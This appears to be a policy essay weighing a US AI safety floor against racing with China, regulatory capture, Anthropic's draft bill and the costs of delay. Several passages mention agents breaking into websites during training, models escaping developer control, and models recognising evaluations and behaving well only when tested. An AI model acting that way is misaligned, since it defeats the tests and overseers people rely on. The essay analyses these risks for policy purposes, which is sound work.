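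None of this happens if the lead is large enough. The leader can obey a minimum *f* and still win if its lead is at least *f* × *e*, where *e* is enmity. With a minimum of 0.8 and enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.4 is enough. Nobody knows how to convert four months into these units, so the model can't be used to tell whether the United States has enough of a lead. But in the model, a minimum that is harmless with a large lead can be self-defeating with a smaller one.

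### Does a longer lead make the leader safer?

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager study races between states in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). They add "decisiveness" to the two-team model. It measures how reliably a small performance advantage wins the race. When decisiveness is extremely high and each state knows the other's capability, their results match those of Armstrong and colleagues, and a longer lead makes the leader more careful.

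When decisiveness is low, luck matters more, so cutting safety gains the two states little and both take more care. The objection to a safety floor is strongest if AI is a highly decisive race, in which whoever is ahead by a few months dominates for good. It is weaker if spies and imitators soon remove any advantage. Rendall and colleagues cite some analysts who expect this.

States' beliefs about each other matter too. In 1957 the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By the time Americans learned in 1961 that the estimate was wrong, they had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four, as Emery-Xu and colleagues recount. An American government that overestimates China's progress could likewise give up safety to stay ahead of a rival that is actually far behind.

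*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that each repeatedly choose whether to deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. A more powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both. When one state has a long lead, the other may therefore gamble on a technology it doesn't yet understand.

An example with invented figures shows when that happens. Suppose the state that is behind would have a 40 percent chance of winning if it deployed now, a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster and a 40 percent chance of losing anyway. If it waited, it would have a 10 percent chance of winning safely and would otherwise lose. If the harm to it from a disaster is 1 and the harm from losing is *e*, its expected harm is 0.2 + 0.4*e* from deploying and 0.9*e* from waiting, so it gambles if *e* is above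 0.4. If deploying gave it only a 5 percent chance of winning, with the same chance of disaster, it would wait even if it thought losing was as bad as a disaster.

The effect of a lead therefore depends on the rival. Stafford and colleagues find that the shared danger rises when a rival catches up if enmity is moderate or the rival is far behind. If enmity is high and the rival is already fairly capable, they find that catching up reduces the danger, because the rival then understands the technology well enough to use it with less risk. They compare such a rival, before it catches up, to a runner who is too far behind to win fairly but close enough to win by cutting a corner.

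A Chinese developer that is four to seven months behind sounds more like that runner than like one who has given up. If so, another month of American lead might not make anyone safer. But the opposite is true if China minds losing less than American politicians assume. The two models also differ in that states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* can wait and learn, whereas those in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model choose their level of safety once. Together, the models give legislators little reason to assume that either a longer or a shorter lead is always safer.

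### What China requires of its own developers

Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy of the nuclear arms race nor public statements that China intends to get there first. They also quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the story of such a race almost entirely to "US-associated actors". But they warn that China may start racing if it believes the United States is doing so. Public statements are limited evidence of a secretive government's plans.

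Chinese developers already face legal requirements, some stricter in form than America's. Since August 2023, a company has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. A 2024 technical standard describes how companies should test their models and lists 31 risks, many of them about political or illegal content. A model must refuse at least 95 percent of the test questions it shouldn't answer and no more than 5 percent of the acceptable ones.

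That is a performance floor with numbers, which most American proposals lack, but it mainly governs what a chatbot may say. The standard doesn't limit how well a model may hack, and the 2023 rules don't apply to models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in mainland China. They wouldn't cover an unreleased agent that broke into foreign websites during training. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in 2025, discusses loss of control and help with weapons, but it is guidance with no penalties.

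The Chinese rules make it less accurate to describe the race as one between a regulated America and an unregulated China. They also show that Beijing can make its developers test models before release, so an agreement between the two countries wouldn't have to create that power. But they don't show that Chinese models are safe enough for people outside China.

### Binding foreign sellers and protecting the lead

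A country can apply its minimum safety requirements to everyone who sells there. The EU's AI Act already covers any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. A Chinese company that earned $1 billion a year from American customers and could meet American requirements for $200 million would have good reason to comply. If it made one version of the model for all its customers, people elsewhere would benefit too. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread of European standards in this way the "Brussels effect".

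This power is limited to controlling access to a country's market. In January 2025 Italy's privacy regulator ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the company's open-weight models. Access to American customers also matters little to a military laboratory, or to a company that keeps its best model for its own research.

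Minimum security requirements can lengthen a country's lead over foreign rivals. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing secrets about the company's AI computers while working for Chinese firms. Suppose the United States is six months ahead, and there is a 40 percent chance that a thief copies its best model and wipes out the lead. The expected lead is then 3.6 months. If stronger security delays American developers by a month but cuts the chance of theft to 10 percent, the expected lead rises to 4.5 months. The same delay would lengthen the expected lead as long as the chance of theft fell below 28 percent.

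Legislators could also make the most expensive requirements conditional on other countries adopting similar ones. A law might require eight weeks of tests whatever other countries do, and let the regulator extend that to six months once China has a similar rule. This differs from OpenAI's clause about matching its competitors' safeguards, because a public body would decide whether foreign rules were good enough. Companies that preferred shorter tests would still put pressure on the regulator.

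Rivals might even have a selfish reason to keep such a bargain. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the lagging state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. Both can have reason to comply without an outside enforcer. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which works within a similar nuclear bargain.

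### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In late September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

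Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen nine days later. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, and Chinese state media reported that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reported an agreement on minimum guardrails, but neither account in Rediff mentions it. Trump made his remark about "globalist regulation" on the same day.

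The dialogue is therefore closer to a disclosure duty than to a minimum safety requirement, and a government that fails to report an incident faces no stated penalty. It could still be useful, because two countries have to agree on what a test shows before they can require the same level of safety. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, though The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that they still disagree over chips and export controls.

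A common minimum standard would also need inspection. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years and checked what left it. Inspectors couldn't track AI models this way, because anyone with access to a model can copy it to another computer. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that states might refuse the monitoring an agreement would require.

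Some rules would be easier to verify than others. The most promising is a limit on the computing power used to train one model, because a large training run needs a building full of chips and a lot of electricity. If 100,000 chips each draw 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the site needs 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide from anyone with satellite images and electricity records. But inspectors would also have to find out what the chips were doing, and Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms eventually to make dangerous AI possible on ordinary hardware. It would be even harder to verify that eight weeks of tests were honest, because inspectors would have to go inside the laboratories, and neither government has let the other's inspectors in.

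### Where leakage is a serious objection

Leakage is a weak objection to rules that keep a developer's own models under control. If Northgate isolates its test environment, N4 is less likely to break into an Australian website, whatever a company in Hangzhou does. The same applies to protecting model weights and reporting incidents. These precautions use up little of a four-month lead, and some of them help preserve it.

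Rivals beyond the law's reach are a stronger objection to safeguards against misuse. If N4 refuses to help with a biological weapon but an equally capable open-weight model with no safeguards appears four months later, a patient terrorist can wait for it. The floor still provides four months of protection, during which health agencies can prepare and software companies can fix the flaws that N4 finds. That may be worth a six-week delay. But if the unprotected model is already available, N4's refusals protect people only from those who don't know about it or can't run it.

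Leakage matters most for a one-sided pace limit. At half speed, the United States would lose its lead in 8 to 14 months if China kept its current pace, so a strict limit needs either a longer lead or an agreement that inspectors can verify. A performance floor is harder to judge in advance. If N4 passes, the floor delays release only by the time the tests take. If N4 fails and Northgate needs a year to fix it, the United States may lose its whole lead, and the regulator has to decide whether releasing a model known to be dangerous is better than letting a foreign rival go first. Release is usually not the better choice if the model might escape its developer's control, because a rival's equally dangerous model would not make N4 any safer.

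## What could a floor cost, and who might capture it?

Even if every foreign rival followed the same rules, a safety floor could harm the people it is meant to protect. The companies it covers might shape it to suit themselves, the regulator might require the wrong precautions, and patients might wait longer for a model that could help cure them.

### When an industry asks for rules

For 40 years, a new airline that wanted to fly between American states needed permission from the Civil Aeronautics Board. In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), the economist George Stigler noted that the board had not approved a single new major airline since its creation in 1938. He argued that industries usually acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. Economists call this regulatory capture. A company can gain even from a rule that is expensive to obey if it costs newcomers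 more.

In 2026 the leading AI developers asked for rules. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) recounts that OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, the same week its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. Reuters reported that OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation on 9 September. Three days later, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow down enough for safety work to keep up. He mentioned that his earlier support for regulation had led to accusations of regulatory capture.

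*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, reports that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within 48 hours. President Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. In response, the article cites Stigler, who argued 50 years earlier that industries generally seek regulation for their own benefit.

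Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) accuses Amodei of trying to raise his rivals' costs. Anthropic is at a disadvantage if it alone lets outside evaluators work in its offices, and a law requiring every developer to do the same would remove that disadvantage. The article cites the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported the ban because it removed their legal competition. According to the article, Amodei plays both roles, making the moral case for rules that would also benefit his company.

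The racing models suggest a more charitable explanation. In the two-team race, a floor of 0.8 raises both teams' expected payoffs because neither has to cut safety to keep up. Developers also can't easily agree on a floor among themselves. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a promise by rivals to slow development could count as an agreement to restrict output under American competition law, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection.

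Both explanations could be true of the same company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the leading company set the pace. A rule that slows everyone equally preserves the leader's position. If Northgate is two months ahead of a rival and each must wait three months before using a new model to build the next, Northgate will still be two months ahead after both have waited.

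### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its own draft bill. Under the draft, outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators but could not tie the payment to the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have 72 hours to report it.

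The draft is weaker in some ways than what Anthropic and Amodei have publicly asked for. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and the company framework for regulating frontier AI published alongside it. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out his November proposals, and Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* details the draft.

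| | June proposals | October draft bill | November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could block a model | A government agency | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Regulators |
| When they could block it | The risk is unacceptable | There is a foreseeable and imminent danger that the model will do over $1 billion of damage, or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt | The risk is unacceptable |
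| What happens to state laws | States keep full authority unless there is a strong federal law | Federal law overrides state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | States may go further in most areas |

The October draft also requires the danger to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. CNA quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calling the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

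Anthropic has an obvious interest in requiring a judge's approval, because the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. That interest doesn't make the requirement wrong. It would also protect other developers from an administration that used safety as a pretext to punish a company it disliked.

Anthropic says the draft reflects its June framework. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the draft is early and private, and Anthropic may have weakened it to win votes. Even so, legislators should compare a developer's essays with the legislative text it gives them, because only that text can become law.

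### Evidence that would separate the two explanations

One test of a developer's credibility is whether it accepts burdens before the law imposes them on its rivals. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) finds Amodei's promise to admit evaluators credible because it requires Anthropic to spend money and give up some secrecy and freedom. The article treats his other proposals as demands because they would also bind competitors.

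Anthropic has accepted some further burdens, including the delay to its next model. It also bars a new model that advances the frontier from helping to develop later ones for 14 days, except in safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. We would expect this from a company that can't sustain a longer wait alone, but also from one that mainly wants to slow its rivals. Amodei describes Anthropic's voluntary measures as experiments, so the company could drop them if Congress did nothing.

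The kind of rule a developer supports reveals more about its motives. Suppose one law requires reports that cost $100 million a year but never blocks a model. Another costs $5 million to comply with but blocks any model that gives usable help with a biological weapon. A leading developer that wants to keep out newcomers would prefer the first. A developer that wants relief from competitive pressure would prefer the second, because the first leaves its large rivals as free to cut safety as before.

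By this test, Anthropic's record is mixed. Amodei's public proposals would let a regulator stop Anthropic's own models, which is hard to explain as a mere barrier to entry. But the draft bill would make an order to stop a model much harder to obtain. Anthropic would show stronger evidence of good faith if it also lobbied in private for the broader power in Amodei's proposals, and supported the rule when a regulator was about to use it against Claude.

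The evaluators also need oversight. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years for evaluation. It adds that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, gets some funding from a charity whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. These connections don't show that either evaluator is biased, but a regulator, not Anthropic, should decide whether they are acceptable.

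The capture objection is stronger against a pace limit than against a safety floor. Limiting how much competitors produce is what a cartel does, unlike requiring them to isolate dangerous tests. Even the second Il Foglio article, which doubts the need for a global agreement on pace, calls for certified containment of test environments, which is an effort floor, as well as rapid incident reports and full liability for negligent releases.

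### Exempting smaller companies

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, called Amodei's plan "a very dangerous idea", Freedom Bunker reports. He argued that if the rules cover only frontier developers with plenty of lawyers, the established companies will write those rules and shut everyone else out. A fixed cost of $50 million a year would take 0.1 percent of a developer's revenue if it earns $50 billion a year, but all of it if it earns $50 million.

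A revenue threshold can remove most of this problem. Anthropic's June framework would apply only to developers that train a model with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test matters because a company could build a dangerous model before selling anything. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly argued for sparing smaller companies that are not at the frontier.

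But a threshold can protect the leaders from their next serious rival. A developer whose revenue grows from $499 million to $501 million would owe the whole $50 million, a tenth of its revenue. If regulators expected everyone to match the $200 million a year that Anthropic reportedly pays Accenture, the same developer would have to spend two-fifths of its revenue. Adding duties gradually would help, and so would a public fund that pays for a growing company's first evaluations.

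Compute thresholds also become less accurate over time, because better algorithms let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing power. The framework therefore proposes a yearly review and an eventual move to thresholds based on capabilities. Those would track danger more closely but rely more on tests.

With thresholds like these, a safety floor is unlikely to drive many start-ups out of business. The greater danger is that the leading developers capture the rule by agreeing to a floor so low that it never stops any of them. They could then tell the public that their models had legal approval, and the rule might also replace stricter state laws.

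### A floor built on bad tests

Regulators that resist capture can still choose the wrong standard. Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from California, points out that nobody can fully explain how a neural network reaches its outputs, which limits what tests can prove. A model might safely answer a thousand questions about biological weapons and fail on the next one because of its wording.

Models can also often recognise a test, which makes its results less reliable. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models both test conversations and real ones. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, now more than a year old, would have picked out the test 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. The study didn't show that models used this ability to deceive anyone.

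The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to testing models for safety on more basic grounds, arguing in "AI Safety Is Not a Model Property" (2024) that danger depends on how people use a model. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a shop or a fraudster, so they would put most defences outside the model, for example in email filters. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they favour making society more resilient over restricting who can build AI, because they argue that restrictions concentrate power in fewer companies and make a failure at one of them more damaging.

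Their argument is a good reason to doubt a performance floor for misuse, especially one that rests on a single score. It is less persuasive about a model that breaks into other people's computers while its developer is still training it, because no email filter or careful customer is there to protect the public. A rule about how the developer isolates and monitors its tests also avoids assuming that safety is a property of the model, because it regulates the company's conduct.

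The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, worries more about regulation holding back useful technology. Its policy analyst Juan Londoño warns against rigid rules that could stifle AI before anyone fully understands its benefits. *Cato's Londoño* quotes his complaint that the White House's testing framework overlooks what the regulation is supposed to achieve. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londoño, 2026), however, he sees a use for federal law if it replaces differing state rules.

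Rigid rules have delayed safer technology. American car regulations required headlamps to have separate high and low beams, which kept out a design that dims only the part of the beam that would dazzle other drivers. Toyota asked NHTSA in 2013 to allow the design, and NHTSA did so in 2022, years after European drivers could buy it. An AI law written in 2023 could have had a similar flaw if it had specified tests of what chatbots say, because those tests would have missed the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

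### Keeping a standard up to date

Legislators can avoid much of this by writing the goal into law and leaving the tests to an agency. Amodei proposes that a qualified agency set the capability thresholds, and his November essay gives no figures for them. The Foundation for American Innovation, a research group that supports the FRONTIER Act, wants licensed private bodies to compete on how well they check developers. It expects developers to avoid checkers that are slow or expensive. Developers might also avoid strict ones, so the scheme depends on the Commerce Department revoking the licences of checkers that do shoddy work.

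A regulator could also ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Northgate might argue that N4 can't help make a weapon, or that its safeguards would block any attempt by N4 to do so. The regulator would then look for flaws in the argument. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, in which 167 people died.

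A safety case can adapt to a new danger faster than a fixed test can, but a company can write a bad one. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire in flight, killing all 14 people aboard. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger because the people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was already safe. AI safety cases could fail in a similar way. thezvi says Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California's SB 53 alongside the policy it actually uses, which suggests a developer may write one document for the regulator and another for itself.

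Expiry dates would make legislators reconsider old rules, but useful rules can lapse if Congress misses the deadline, as America's security rules for high-risk chemical plants did in July 2023. It would be safer if only the individual test requirements expired every two years, while the duty to keep models safe and the agency's power to enforce it remained in place.

Even imperfect tests can support a modest floor. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, models a test that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk of causing a catastrophe. If the risk stays the same between tests, a system with a 10 percent risk passes five in a row 59 percent of the time and one with a 20 percent risk 33 percent of the time, so the tests barely separate them. But a system with an 80 percent risk passes all five only about once in 3,000 attempts. A regulator could use such tests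 to stop the worst models without claiming that the others are safe. The tests wouldn't stop a dangerous model that recognised every one and behaved well during it.

### New drugs after 1962

Amodei's father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. If a safety requirement delays a cure by even a month, some people who would have lived will die, though nobody may ever know who they were.

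American drug regulation offers the best-known evidence on this kind of loss. Under a 1938 law, a company could generally sell a new drug unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected to its safety within a fixed time. The sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. An FDA reviewer had kept it off the American market under the 1938 law, but Congress still tightened the rules in 1962, requiring companies to get the FDA's approval before selling a new drug and to show that it worked.

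The economist Sam Peltzman studied the amendments in "An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation" (1973). The number of new drugs fell from just over 40 a year in 1951–62 to about 16 a year in 1963–70, and he blamed the amendments for the whole fall. He also thought that the market had already punished companies that sold useless drugs, and that patients therefore lost much more from missing good drugs than they gained from avoiding bad ones.

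Critics doubt both parts of this argument. The number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and it fell in other countries too. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas (1978) compared America with Britain, which had not introduced the same requirements. They found that new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in America during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. Regulation therefore seems to have made a difference, but a worldwide decline explains much of the fall that Peltzman blamed on it.

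Doctors had also gone on prescribing many drugs that didn't work. When the FDA reviewed 3,443 products introduced between 1938 and 1962, it found that 1,051, nearly a third, were ineffective. This is strong evidence against Peltzman's belief that the market had already dealt with ineffective drugs, and it means that a simple count of new drugs exaggerates what patients lost.

The market gives outsiders even less protection from AI than it gave patients from useless drugs, because outsiders aren't customers. Still, the delays Peltzman described were real, and a regulator has an incentive to ignore them because newspapers report the victims of a drug the FDA approved by mistake more readily than the patients who died waiting for a drug to be approved.

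### Bostrom's case for hurrying

Nick Bostrom, one of the researchers who modelled the two-team race, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, rather than to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people already die every day, he argues, and superintelligence might cure disease and ageing.

He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. Launching it with a probability *x* of killing everyone at once then raises life expectancy whenever

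(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means whenever *x* is below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33 percent.

This calculation compares launching immediately with never launching. When Bostrom adds the option of waiting while safety improves, the best choice is often a delay of months or a few years. He expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers have a system they could deploy, because researchers can then study the actual system. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

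Bostrom's conclusions depend on counting only people who are already alive and setting aside everyone who might live later. In a reply to readers, he says he would not argue that this is the correct view. He acknowledges that it might make sense to wait 50 years if other medicine sharply reduced deaths from ageing. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for racing ahead abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström, who is 58, worries that an AI catastrophe will kill him before he reaches 65.

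A risk worth taking for oneself may still be wrong to impose on others. Bostrom points out that old and sick people have reason to want an earlier launch than young and healthy people do. His paper shows that delay harms some people, but it doesn't show that a developer has the right to choose between them and everyone else.

### How much risk a month must remove

A rough calculation shows when delaying a model by a month would save more lives than it loses. Suppose the model would prevent a certain share of the world's deaths as soon as it came out, and the delay would postpone that benefit. Suppose also that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, that every life counts equally, and that later generations don't count. About 170,000 people die each day, or 5.2 million a month, so the lives lost to waiting would be that share of 5.2 million. To break even, the delay would have to reduce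 the chance of catastrophe by the number of lives lost to waiting divided by 8 billion.

| Share of all deaths the model would prevent | Lives lost by waiting a month | Reduction in the chance of catastrophe needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5.2 million | 0.065 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,500 |
| One in ten | 520,000 | About 1 in 15,000 |
| One in 100 | 52,000 | About 1 in 150,000 |

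Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it well, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Even if the delay postponed a cure for every cause of death, two years would need to remove only about 1.6 percentage points of risk to break even. In Gan's main example, the strictest common limit on research adds 51 months of delay and removes 69 points of risk, or about 1.4 points a month. That is roughly 20 times the break-even figure in the first row, although Gan's inputs are only illustrative.

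If the possible catastrophe would kill 80 million people instead of everyone, each figure in the last column would be 100 times as large. A month's delay to a model that prevented all deaths would then have to cut the risk by 6.5 percentage points, which few safety tests could plausibly do. Counting future generations would lower the reduction required in the extinction case, because extinction would prevent them from existing.

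The delay must also improve safety. If Northgate spends the month writing a report that nobody reads, people die because of the wait and the risk stays the same. Bostrom's model of testing favours a rule that allows a quick launch after repeated passes and a longer wait after failures. He adds that this helps only if the people in charge are willing to let the results change their decision. A developer in a close race may not be willing, which is a reason for the law to require developers to act on failed tests.
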